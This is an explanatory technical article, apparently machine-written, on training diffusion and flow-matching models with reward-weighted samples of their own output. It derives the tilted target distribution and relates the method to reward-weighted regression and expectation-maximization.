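# Training diffusion models on their own reward-weighted samples

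## What does it mean to train a diffusion model on its own weighted samples?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, video, molecular structures or other data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Developers first train it on a large collection of examples, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model imitates the whole collection, including the dull and off-topic examples. Users usually want something narrower, such as pictures that people like or proteins that stay stable.

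To train a diffusion model on its own weighted samples, the developer has the model generate a batch, scores each sample for quality, and runs the ordinary training procedure again on that batch, giving better samples more weight. This requires no examples beyond those the model generates. The method derives from reward-weighted regression, an older reinforcement learning technique.

### How a diffusion model learns and generates

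Pretraining turns generation into a regression problem. Take a clean example $x$, draw a vector $\epsilon$ of Gaussian noise of the same size, pick a random time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \alpha_t\, x + \sigma_t\, \epsilon.$$

The coefficients $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ follow a schedule that the developer chooses beforehand. At $t=0$ the mixture is all example, and at $t=1$ it is nearly all noise. The network, with parameters $\theta$, receives $x_t$ and $t$ and outputs an estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ of the noise. The denoising loss is the squared error of that estimate:

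$$L_{\text{denoise}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t,\epsilon}\big[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2\,\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random examples, times and noise vectors, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ adds up the squared errors over all pixels or coordinates.

This simple form comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). The paper's derivation from probability theory produced an additional factor for each noise level. Dropping it improved FID, the standard measure of image quality (lower is better), from 13.51 to 3.17 on a collection of small photographs. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that a factor that depends only on the noise level doesn't change the ideal prediction. Weighted self-training relies on factors that depend on the example, which do change it.

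Many clean examples could have produced the same noisy $x_t$, so no network can recover $\epsilon$ exactly. Under squared error, the best output is $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid x_t]$, the average noise over all these examples, with each counted in proportion to its probability given $x_t$. Giving some examples more weight in training shifts this average toward the noise values they imply.

Generation runs the other way, from pure noise at $t=1$ to a clean sample at $t=0$. At each step, the sampler uses the noise estimate to estimate the clean sample as $(x_t-\sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t))/\alpha_t$. It moves part of the way toward that estimate, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats at a lower noise level. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps per image.

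Flow matching is a close relative, which Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, presented as a framework with diffusion as a special case. Its most common version mixes example and noise along a straight line, $x_t=(1-t)x+t\epsilon$, and the network predicts the velocity $\epsilon-x$ at which the mixture travels along that line as $t$ grows:

$$L_{\text{FM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t,\epsilon}\big[\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-(\epsilon-x)\|^2\,\big].$$

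To generate a sample, the sampler follows the learned velocity backward from noise to data by solving an ordinary differential equation, without adding fresh noise. (*Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) and some other texts reverse the direction of time, so their target is $x-\epsilon$.) A network that predicts velocity and one that predicts noise hold the same information. On the straight line, $\epsilon = x_t+(1-t)(\epsilon-x)$, so an estimate of the velocity also gives an estimate of the noise. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) therefore uses one regression loss for both, changing only whether the target is the noise, the velocity or the clean sample. A weight on the example enters the loss in the same place whichever target is used.

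### Score, reward and the tilted distribution

A trained denoiser also supplies the score, which is the gradient of the log density of noised data:

$$s_t(x_t)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t) = -\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\mid x_t]\,/\,\sigma_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the density of the noisy mixtures at time $t$. The score points toward regions where noised data are denser. It has nothing to do with marks for quality. The number for quality is the reward, $r(x)$, and it may come from a network trained on human ratings, from a measure of how well a picture fits its text prompt, or from a docking simulation of a molecule. Weighting uses only the value of $r(x)$, never its derivative, so the reward can be a black box.

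The pretrained distribution, $p_{\text{pre}}$, is what the model generates before any fine-tuning. With the denoising steps numbered from $T$ down to 1, and $x_k$ for the state after which $k$ steps remain, it is

$$p_{\text{pre}}(x_0)=\int p(x_T)\prod_{k=1}^{T}p(x_{k-1}\mid x_k)\;dx_1\cdots dx_T .$$

The integral runs over every denoising path that ends in $x_0$, so computing the probability of a given image is intractable in general, and it takes a lot of computation even for the deterministic flow models. Drawing a sample from $p_{\text{pre}}$ takes only one run of the sampler. Weighted training is appealing largely because its basic form needs samples but not their probabilities.

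Multiply $p_{\text{pre}}$ by a non-negative weight, rescale so that the total is one, and the result is a tilted distribution. The usual target takes an exponential weight:

$$p^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,\exp(r(x)/\lambda)}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{pre}}}\big[\exp(r(x)/\lambda)\big].$$

The temperature $\lambda>0$ sets how strongly the reward reshapes the distribution. Suppose 90% of a model's images are plain, with reward 0, and 10% are striking, with reward 1. Tilting raises the share of striking images to 11% at $\lambda=10$, 23% at $\lambda=1$, and 86% at $\lambda=0.25$. Because tilting only multiplies existing probabilities, images that the pretrained model never generates stay at probability zero at any temperature.

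KL divergence measures how far a distribution $q$ has moved from a distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\log q(x)-\log p(x)\big].$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. In the example, the divergence of the tilted distribution from the pretrained one is 0.07 nats at $\lambda=1$ and 1.58 nats at $\lambda=0.25$.

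KL divergence also explains why the exponential weight is the standard choice. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, start from a compromise: find the distribution $q$ with the highest average reward, minus a penalty of $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}})$ for straying from the pretrained model. The definition of $p^*$ gives $r(x)=\lambda\log p^*(x)-\lambda\log p_{\text{pre}}(x)+\lambda\log Z$. Putting this into the objective leaves

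$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(x)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}})=\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*),$$

which is largest exactly when $q=p^*$. Pure reward maximisation has no such compromise in it and would put all probability on the best sample.

### Three targets with one formula

The most familiar source of reward is human preference. People rate or compare images, a second network learns to predict their judgments, and its output serves as $r$. The choice of temperature is then subjective, because no law determines how many nats a point of aesthetic rating corresponds to.

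When the aim is to match a class or a measurement, probability theory determines both the reward and $\lambda$. *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Denker, Padhy et al., 2025) sets $r(x)=\log p(y\mid x)$, the log probability of the observation $y$ if $x$ were the truth. With $\lambda=1$, the weight is $p(y\mid x)$, and the tilted distribution is the posterior given by Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior. The experiments include generating handwritten digits of a chosen class, where $y$ is the class label, and recovering sharp images from low-resolution ones, where $y$ is the low-resolution image.

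The third kind of target comes from physics. A system in thermal equilibrium takes configuration $x$ with probability proportional to $\exp(-E(x)/\lambda)$, where $E$ is its energy and $\lambda$ its temperature in energy units. This Boltzmann distribution is a uniform distribution tilted by the reward $-E(x)$. *Lattice Configuration Generation with a Self-Learning Diffusion Model* (2026) starts from configurations drawn uniformly, which correspond to infinite temperature, and lowers the temperature in steps. At each step, it reweights configurations to train the score for the next temperature. The method doesn't need an existing dataset of equilibrium configurations.

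### One round

A round in its basic form has four steps.

1. Generate $N$ samples $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with the current model.
2. Compute the reward $r(x_i)$ of each.
3. Turn the rewards into non-negative weights, for instance $w(x_i)=\exp(r(x_i)/\lambda)$. Dividing by the batch average keeps the size of the training steps steady.
4. Treat the samples as clean examples, add noise to them afresh, and train on the weighted loss

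$$L_w(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,t,\epsilon}\big[\,w(x)\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2\,\big].$$

For flow matching, the same $w(x)$ multiplies the velocity error. *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the training samples come from a distribution $q$ and the training succeeds completely, the new model generates samples from a distribution proportional to $w(x)\,q(x)$.

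The fourth step needs only the finished sample and its weight, so the computer never has to store a generation run or send gradients back through its many steps. Without this memory saving, a method may not run on large image models.

Text-to-image models also take a prompt $c$, and each prompt has its own pretrained distribution, tilted distribution and constant $Z(c)$. Dividing the weights by $Z(c)$ does not change the ideal prediction for any prompt, but it keeps prompts with high rewards from dominating the training.

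### Weighting, resampling and filtering

A developer can also apply the weights by resampling the data instead of multiplying the loss. In *Generating DDPM-based Samples from Tilted Distributions*, Mandal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) draw a new dataset of the same size from the old one, with replacement, picking each item with probability $w_i/\sum_j w_j$. They then train with the ordinary, unweighted loss. If four samples have weights 1, 1, 2 and 4, each draw picks them with probabilities 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so on average each contributes the same share of the loss as it would if the loss were weighted. One of their demonstrations tilts a dataset of daily temperature maps of India by mean temperature, and a positive tilt makes hot days more common. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (2025) presents the same method for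 reward-tilted targets and emphasizes that it requires no reinforcement learning techniques.

Filtering is the case where a sample gets weight 1 if its reward exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The tilted distribution is then the pretrained distribution restricted to samples above the threshold. REST and RAFT, two fine-tuning methods for language and diffusion models, take a similar approach and keep only the top-ranked samples. If a method keeps a fixed fraction of each batch instead of fixing the threshold, the threshold rises as the model improves, so the same image can have weight 1 in one round and 0 in a later one.

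Weighting, resampling and filtering are all the same operation, and the choice among them is mostly practical. Weighting uses every sample but wastes computation on those with weights near zero. Resampling avoids this but introduces duplicates and some extra randomness. Filtering is the simplest but ignores all differences among the samples it keeps. A developer can also skip the training and instead generate many samples at the time of use, showing only the best. This takes extra computation for every image, whereas training is done once. Uehara and colleagues note that filtering at use works well when the pretrained model often produces good samples, but becomes very inefficient when it doesn't.

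### The main design choices

The weight formula determines the target. Fan and colleagues state their basic result for weights proportional to the reward, which makes the target depend on where the reward scale has its zero. With rewards 0 and 1 in the earlier example, proportional weights eliminate plain images. If both rewards are one point higher, striking images make up only 18% of the target. Exponential weights do not have this problem, because a constant added to every reward cancels against $Z$.

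A fixed set of samples, generated once by the pretrained model or taken from a dataset, gives a stable target, but Uehara and colleagues warn that it may be hard for the model to exceed the best rewards in the set. Drawing new samples from the current model each round lets it explore further, but also reapplies the weight each time. Without a correction, this repeated weighting drives the model toward a single best output.

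The remaining choice is whether to keep the model close to its pretrained state. Fan and colleagues do this by penalizing the Wasserstein distance between the current and pretrained models, which is roughly how far one model's samples would have to move to match the other's. They prefer it to KL divergence because KL requires heavy computation for flow models. Denker and colleagues instead correct the sample weights for how far the current model has already moved from the pretrained one, so that the tilted distribution remains the target in every round.

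## Why does weighting the training loss change what the model generates?

Weighting the training examples shifts the average that the network learns at each noisy point. The sampler uses these averages at every step from noise to image, and the shifts make it generate exactly the tilted distribution, which is proportional to $w(x)q(x)$, where $w(x)$ is the weight on example $x$ and $q$ is the distribution of the training samples.

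### The best prediction at one noisy point

Fix a time $t$ and a noisy point $x_t$. Write $u$ for the regression target, which is $\epsilon$ if the network predicts noise and $\epsilon-x$ if it predicts velocity. The network's output at this point is a single vector $v$, and its share of the weighted loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\|v-u\|^2 \mid x_t\big]=\|v\|^2\,\mathbb{E}[w\mid x_t]-2\,v\cdot\mathbb{E}[w\,u\mid x_t]+\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\|u\|^2\mid x_t\big].$$

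Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives

$$v^*(x_t,t)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,u\mid x_t]}{\mathbb{E}[w\mid x_t]}.$$

If the average weight at $x_t$ is positive, the loss is an upward-opening parabola in $v$, so this is its only minimum. If all examples have the same weight, it cancels from the fraction, so weighting changes the prediction only when clean examples that can produce the same $x_t$ have different weights.

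Suppose only two clean values, −1 and +1, could have produced $x_t$, and they are equally likely. With equal weights, the best estimate of the clean value is 0. With weight 1 on −1 and weight 3 on +1, it is $(-1+3)/4=0.5$. The sampler steps toward this estimate, so more of its paths end at +1. Once a path is close to +1 and little noise remains, −1 is no longer a plausible clean value. The weight of +1 then cancels, and the prediction is the same as before fine-tuning. The weights therefore change the predictions mainly early in generation, when both values are still plausible.

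### From the average to the tilted distribution

Let $q_w(x)=w(x)q(x)/Z$ be the tilted distribution, with $Z=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[w(x)]$. An ordinary, unweighted model trained on samples from $q_w$ would learn the average of $u$ under $q_w(x\mid x_t)$. Noise mixes with an example in the same way wherever the example comes from, so the density $p(x_t\mid x)$ of a noisy point given its clean example stays the same. Bayes' rule then gives

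$$q_w(x\mid x_t)=\frac{w(x)\,q(x)\,p(x_t\mid x)}{\int w(x')\,q(x')\,p(x_t\mid x')\,dx'}=\frac{w(x)\,q(x\mid x_t)}{\mathbb{E}_q[w\mid x_t]}.$$

On the straight-line path, the target $u=\epsilon-x$ equals $(x_t-x)/t$, so $x$ and $x_t$ determine it. Averaging $u$ over $q_w(x\mid x_t)$ gives $\mathbb{E}_q[w\,u\mid x_t]/\mathbb{E}_q[w\mid x_t]$, which is $v^*$. Weighted training on samples from $q$ therefore has the same ideal velocity field as ordinary training on samples from $q_w$.

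Lipman, Chen and colleagues proved the basic theorem of flow matching, which implies that this field generates $q_w$. Many straight lines between noise and data cross at $x_t$, but the flow of probability through that point depends only on their average velocity. Samples that follow the average velocity therefore have the same distribution at each time as samples that follow the individual lines, and at $t=0$ that distribution is $q_w$.

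Fan and colleagues prove their Theorem 1 by a shorter route. Let $\ell_\theta(x)$ be the network's average squared error on the clean example $x$, over all times and noise vectors. Then

$$L_w(\theta)=\int w(x)\,q(x)\,\ell_\theta(x)\,dx=Z\int q_w(x)\,\ell_\theta(x)\,dx.$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on $\theta$, the two losses rank all networks in the same order and their gradients differ only by a constant factor, even for imperfect networks. In expectation, weighted training is therefore equivalent to ordinary training on the tilted distribution, but it doesn't require samples from that distribution.

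*Energy-Weighted Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) derives the same velocity field in closed form, along with a version for networks that predict the score. The samples need not come from a pretrained model. *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching* (2025), a paper on sampling physical systems, draws them from an arbitrary proposal distribution and uses importance weights to correct for the difference from the target.

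### What the result assumes

The training samples must represent $q$, but the sampling method can prevent this. Classifier-free guidance, a common way to make images follow their prompts more closely, runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, warn that guided samples come from a sharper distribution than the one the network defines. They generate their training samples without guidance, which also halves the computation needed for sampling. If a developer uses guided samples, the theorem still holds, but $q$ becomes the guided distribution and the model learns a tilted version of it.

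The weights must be non-negative, and their mean $Z$ must be positive and finite. With negative weights, $q_w$ may no longer be a probability distribution, and if the average weight at some $x_t$ is negative, the loss there has no minimum. The mean can be infinite if the reward grows too fast. For example, if $q$ is a standard normal and $r(x)=x^2/2$, the weight $\exp(r(x))$ cancels the decay of the density, leaving a constant that can't be normalized over the real line. Bounded rewards avoid this problem. The weight may depend only on the finished sample and the prompt, if there is one, and not on the noise added during training.

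Finally, the sampler must start from the right noise distribution and follow the learned field accurately. Large steps introduce errors that the loss does not measure.

### A worked example

Let $q$ be the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Take the reward $r(x)=-(x-2)^2/2$, which is highest at $x=2$, and the weight $w(x)=\exp(r(x))$, so the temperature is 1. A sample at 2 has weight 1, a sample at 0 has weight 0.14, and a sample at −2 has weight 0.0003. Multiplying density and weight gives

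$$q(x)\,w(x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2}{2}-\frac{(x-2)^2}{2}\Big)=\exp\!\big(-(x-1)^2-1\big).$$

This is a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/2. One round moves the mean of the model's output halfway to the best value and narrows its spread. The average reward rises from −2.5 to −0.75, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.60 nats.

The network learns this through its velocity field. At $t=1/2$, the clean values behind $x_t$ have mean $x_t$ and variance 1/2, so the original model's velocity is $\mathbb{E}[(x_t-x)/t\mid x_t]=0$ everywhere. Weighting moves the mean clean value to $(2x_t+2)/3$, and the velocity becomes

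$$v^*(x_t,\tfrac12)=2\Big(x_t-\frac{2x_t+2}{3}\Big)=\tfrac23\,(x_t-2).$$

This is negative for $x_t$ below 2, and since generation runs backward in time, the sampler moves such points up, toward 2. Over the whole run, the original model's deterministic sampler maps starting noise $z$ to the output $z$, while the fine-tuned model's sampler maps it to $1+z/\sqrt2$.

### Why the reward needs no gradient

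During training, each finished sample has a fixed weight, so the derivative of $w(x)\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-u\|^2$ with respect to $\theta$ involves the derivative of the network's output but not that of the reward $r$. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner et al., 2023) could therefore reward images for their file size after JPEG compression, favoring small files in one task and large files in another.

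The weighted loss still captures how the expected weight changes from place to place. Writing $q_t$ and $q_{w,t}$ for the noised versions of $q$ and $q_w$, the scores satisfy

$$\nabla\log q_{w,t}(x_t)=\nabla\log q_t(x_t)+\nabla\log\mathbb{E}_q[w(x)\mid x_t].$$

Zhang and colleagues describe earlier methods that train an additional network to estimate the last term, whereas weighted regression learns the sum directly. If examples with high weights are more common on one side of a noisy point, the average shifts toward that side. The method compares many samples instead of differentiating the reward.

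Even when the reward's gradient is available, evaluating it at the noisy point $x_t$ gives the wrong extra term. In the worked example at $t=1/2$, the correct term, which accounts for uncertainty about the final sample, is $\tfrac23(2-x_t)$. The reward's gradient is $2-x_t$, which is 50% too large.

Classifier-free guidance has a related error. Suppose the aim is to strengthen a class label $c$ with the weight $p(c\mid x)^\beta$. The correct term averages $p(c\mid x)^\beta$ over the possible clean samples, but guidance in effect averages $p(c\mid x)$ first and then raises the result to the power $\beta$. The two agree at $\beta=1$. In small demonstrations by Zhang and colleagues, guidance missed the intended distribution for $\beta>1$, while weighted training reproduced it.

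### The objection that the loss is only a bound

Black and colleagues called reward-weighted diffusion training "not theoretically justified" and concluded that it optimizes expected reward very approximately. Reinforcement learning theory supports weighting an exact log likelihood by exponentiated rewards, but the denoising loss only bounds the log likelihood of a finished image. Their alternative, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), treats each denoising step as a decision. With a standard sampler, each step draws from a normal distribution with a known mean, so its probability is easy to compute exactly.

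The objection doesn't affect the result above, because the derivation uses only conditional averages and Bayes' rule, not the likelihood. Pretraining also minimizes a bound, and developers still expect it to reproduce the data distribution. Since the weighted loss equals $Z$ times the ordinary loss on $q_w$, weighted training has the same justification as pretraining.

The likelihood argument leads to the same target. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, prove a bound that holds for any data distribution that meets some regularity conditions. With the tilted distribution as the data, it reads

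$$\mathrm{KL}(q_w\,\|\,p_\theta)\;\le\;\frac12\int_0^1 g(t)^2\,\mathbb{E}_{q_{w,t}}\big[\|s_\theta(x_t,t)-\nabla\log q_{w,t}(x_t)\|^2\big]\,dt+\mathrm{KL}(q_{w,1}\,\|\,\pi).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the output distribution of the stochastic sampler, $s_\theta$ is the learned score, $g(t)$ is the noise strength and $\pi$ is the distribution of the starting noise. If the learned score is correct and $\pi$ matches the distribution of fully noised samples from $q_w$, the right side is zero, so the bound is exact and the model generates exactly $q_w$.

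Uehara and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using the exact probabilities of individual denoising steps, which DDPO also uses. They show that if the model is unrestricted, maximizing the log probability of each step, weighted by the exponentiated reward of the finished sample, gives the optimal denoising process. For normally distributed steps, the resulting loss closely resembles the weighted denoising loss.

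DDPO is also closer to weighted denoising than the objection suggests. In *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025), Xue, Ge and colleagues prove that, at each noise level, DDPO's gradient at the current parameters points in the same direction as the gradient of a denoising loss weighted by the advantage, apart from errors due to finite step size. These weights can be negative. DDPO's regression target is the slightly less noisy state that the sampler reached, not the finished sample. This makes the target more variable but doesn't change the ideal prediction. When Xue and colleagues pretrained image models with such noisy targets, the models took longer to reach a given quality.

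Researchers have also moved toward using the bound in practice. Choi and colleagues compared policy-gradient methods on the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and found that estimating likelihood with the bound, from the finished image alone, mattered more than the choice of policy-gradient loss. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) drops likelihood and starts from velocity regression weighted by reward.

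Black and colleagues are right in one respect, because one round of weighting at a fixed temperature does not optimize for their goal, which was the highest expected reward with no penalty for leaving the pretrained distribution. In the worked example, it reaches an average reward of −0.75, while a model that always outputs 2 would get 0. This gap comes from the choice of target and would remain even if the likelihood were exact.

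### What still matters for real networks

The factor given to each noise level affects the result because a finite network has to trade errors at some noisy points against errors at others, whereas an unrestricted one can find the best prediction at every point separately. The bound by Song and colleagues requires a particular factor. Xue and colleagues found that simpler factors worked better in practice than the one likelihood theory recommends.

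The sampler matters too. Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching*, prove that matching the score alone is not enough to maximize the likelihood under the deterministic sampler. Their bound also requires controlling errors in higher derivatives. Fan and colleagues bound the squared Wasserstein distance by $e^{2L}$ times the average squared difference between two velocity fields, where $L$ limits how fast the velocity changes with position. The factor is 7.4 for $L=1$ but about 22,000 for $L=5$, so the guarantee is weak for steep fields.

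With a finite number $N$ of distinct samples, the exact minimizer of the weighted loss would only reproduce them, generating sample $i$ with probability $w_i/\sum_j w_j$. To generate anything new, the network must smooth between the samples, which means it doesn't reach the exact minimum.

After short training, the model's velocity field is somewhere between the old and new ones. If training in the worked example stops when the velocity is halfway between them everywhere, solving the sampler's equation gives a normal distribution with mean 0.56 and variance 0.71. A tilted distribution with that mean would have variance 0.72, so stopping early here is almost like raising the temperature to about 2.6. In a large network, some parts of the field may change much faster than others, and the result need not resemble a tilted distribution at any temperature.

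## How is this related to reward-weighted regression?

Weighted training of a diffusion model is reward-weighted regression, a method from robotics, with the finished image treated as a single action. Reward-weighted regression's guarantee of improvement comes from expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical method that fits a model by alternately reweighting the data and refitting the model.

### From relative payoffs to robot arms

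In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state $s$, draws an action $a$ from a policy $\pi(a\mid s)$, and receives a reward. Policy gradient methods improve the policy by taking small steps in the direction that raises expected reward. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) studied the relative payoff procedure, a rule Hinton had introduced in 1989 that does not follow a gradient. By mapping it onto a form of expectation-maximization (EM), they showed that under some conditions it must raise the mean reward, even though it can change the parameters by large amounts.

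Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, extended the idea to robot arms and gave the method its name. The arm had to find motor commands that moved its hand along a path with little effort, without a prior model of its own mechanics. The policy drew each command from a normal distribution whose mean was linear in features of the state. The log density of a normal distribution is a negative squared error plus terms that don't involve the mean, so fitting the policy to weighted actions becomes weighted least squares:

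$$\theta_{\text{new}}=(\Phi^\top W\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top W\,Y.$$

The rows of $\Phi$ hold the features of the visited states, $Y$ holds the actions taken, and the diagonal matrix $W$ holds the weights. The weighted denoising loss is also a weighted squared error, but its target is noise or velocity instead of an action.

In simulation, a three-joint arm learned commands almost identical to the analytical optimum after about two hours of real-time training. A seven-joint arm trained for about six hours and followed the path nearly as well, though its commands were further from the optimum.

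### Why reweighting and refitting raise the reward

Take a single state, and let $q$ be the distribution of the current model's outputs, $p_\theta$ the model to be fitted, and $r(x)>0$ the reward. For any distribution $h$ that gives positive probability to every output,

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[r]=\log\mathbb{E}_h\Big[\frac{p_\theta(x)\,r(x)}{h(x)}\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_h\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)\,r(x)}{h(x)}\Big]=F(h,\theta).$$

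The inequality holds because the log of an average is at least the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). EM raises the lower bound $F$ in two steps.

1. **Reweight.** Keep the model at $q$ and choose the best $h$. The gap between the two sides is $\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,q_w)$, where $q_w(x)=r(x)\,q(x)/\mathbb{E}_q[r]$. Choosing $h=q_w$ closes it.
2. **Refit.** Keep $h=q_w$ and choose $\theta$. Only $\log p_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, so this step maximizes $\mathbb{E}_q[r(x)\log p_\theta(x)]$, the log likelihood of the old samples weighted by their rewards.

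After the first step, $F$ equals the log of the current expected reward. The second step doesn't lower $F$, and the new model's log expected reward is at least $F$, so the expected reward cannot fall. This holds even if the refit doesn't find the best parameters, as long as it doesn't lower the weighted log likelihood.

Suppose a model has three outputs with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 1, 2 and 4. Its mean reward is 1.6. Multiplying each probability by its reward gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and dividing by their sum gives 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The mean reward is now 2.125, higher than the 1.83 guaranteed by the lower bound.

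The exact gain follows from the definition of $q_w$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_w}[r]-\mathbb{E}_q[r]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r^2]}{\mathbb{E}_q[r]}-\mathbb{E}_q[r]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_q(r)}{\mathbb{E}_q[r]}.$$

In the example, the variance is 0.84, and $0.84/1.6=0.525$, as expected. If all of a model's outputs earn the same reward, the model gains nothing, because weighting them equally leaves their distribution unchanged.

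*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) gives the derivation for a weight $w=f(r)$, for any non-negative, non-decreasing function $f$. EM then guarantees that the average of $f(r)$ doesn't fall. If the refit is exact, the average of $r$ doesn't fall either, because it changes by $\mathrm{Cov}_q(w,r)/\mathbb{E}_q[w]$, which is never negative because $f$ is non-decreasing.

Adding a positive constant $c$ to every reward changes linear weights (those proportional to the reward) but not exponential ones (see the first section). The variance stays the same, but the gain from linear weights falls to $\mathrm{Var}_q(r)/(\mathbb{E}_q[r]+c)$. With $c=10$, the gain in the example drops from 0.525 to 0.072. Multiplying every reward by a constant doesn't change linear weights, because the constant cancels, but it changes exponential weights in the same way as changing the temperature.

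### Where the exponential weight comes from

Peters and Schaal needed positive weights but had unbounded costs, so they used weights that fall exponentially with cost. Their algorithm also adjusted the temperature, setting it each round to the weighted average cost. In a one-dimensional test, this made learning about four times as fast as with a fixed temperature.

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, obtain the exponential from a limit on how far the policy may move in one update. For a single state, the problem is to find the distribution $p$ with the highest mean reward subject to $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\le\varepsilon$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the limit, this becomes the KL-penalized objective from the first section, with $q$ in place of the pretrained distribution. The solution is again a tilted distribution:

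$$p(x)\;\propto\;q(x)\,\exp(r(x)/\lambda).$$

The temperature is thus the rate, in reward per nat, at which expected reward rises as the limit $\varepsilon$ on KL divergence is loosened. A stricter limit gives a higher temperature, so the weights vary less between samples. The reference $q$ changes every round because it comes from the model that generated the latest samples.

Exponential weights achieve the highest possible mean reward at a given KL divergence from $q$. In the three-output example, linear weights reach a mean reward of 2.125 at a KL divergence of 0.137 nats, while exponential weights with $\lambda\approx2.2$ reach 2.14 at the same divergence. The difference is small, so the main practical advantages of exponential weights are that they work with negative rewards and that the temperature controls their strength.

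### Refitting as a projection

A network may be unable to represent the reweighted distribution $q_w$ exactly. Maximizing the weighted log likelihood is equivalent to minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(q_w\,\|\,p_\theta)$, so Peng and colleagues describe the refit as a projection of the ideal policy onto the policies the network can represent. This divergence is the average of $\log(q_w/p_\theta)$ over samples from $q_w$. The refit favors covering all of $q_w$, because the divergence becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to outputs that are common under $q_w$, but increases much less if the model puts extra probability where $q_w$ has little.

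Suppose the target has two equal peaks at −3 and +3, each with variance 1, and the model can only be a single normal distribution. The best fit has mean 0 and variance 10. It covers both peaks, but 36% of its samples fall within 1.5 of zero, compared with 7% of the target's. Directly maximizing reward minus a KL penalty would instead minimize the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,q_w)$, and the model would cover only one peak. The two approaches have the same ideal solution but make opposite errors when the network can't represent it. Diffusion models can represent many peaks at once, so the two approaches differ much less for them than for the normally distributed policies of early robotics.

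### What advantage weighting added

Plain reward-weighted regression performed poorly with neural networks. On a simulated running task, HalfCheetah, Peng and colleagues measured an average return (total reward per episode) of 1,400 for the plain method and 9,136 for their own. When a simulated humanoid had to imitate a cartwheel, the plain method scored 0.03 and theirs scored 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. On an easier task with a trotting dog, both methods scored 0.86.

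Their algorithm replaces the return with the advantage, which is the return minus a learned estimate of the average return from that state. This baseline is constant within a state, so it cancels when the exponential weights are normalized. It matters when one network learns many states together, because the practical loss doesn't divide by each state's normalizing constant. Without the baseline, states with high returns would dominate. For example, if one prompt's rewards range from 1 to 2 and another's from 5 to 6, the second prompt's weights are about 55 times as large at $\lambda=1$. Subtracting each prompt's average reward removes this imbalance.

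The other important change was to reuse the 50,000 most recent samples instead of discarding each batch after one update. The reference distribution then becomes a mixture of past policies. Keeping more samples made training more stable but could slow it, because the mixture changed more slowly and the KL limit kept the new policy close to that mixture. Peng and colleagues also capped the exponential weights, since a rare, very large one could destabilize training.

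### What is proved about convergence

EM guarantees that the reward doesn't fall, but in general EM methods can stop at a local optimum or a saddle point. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved a stronger result for linear weights. The exact update in state $s$ is

$$\pi_{n+1}(a\mid s)=\frac{Q_n(s,a)\,\pi_n(a\mid s)}{V_n(s)},$$

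where $Q_n(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ and then following the current policy, and $V_n(s)$ is its average over the policy's actions. Repeating this update concentrates the policy on the best actions in every state.

The proof assumes positive, bounded rewards, exact expected returns, and an initial policy that gives every action positive probability. States and actions must lie in closed, bounded sets, and rewards and transitions must vary continuously. The most restrictive condition is that there is no function approximation. The update must change each state's policy exactly and without affecting the policy in other states, which neural networks don't do. With function approximation, Štrupl and colleagues expect convergence to a local optimum at best.

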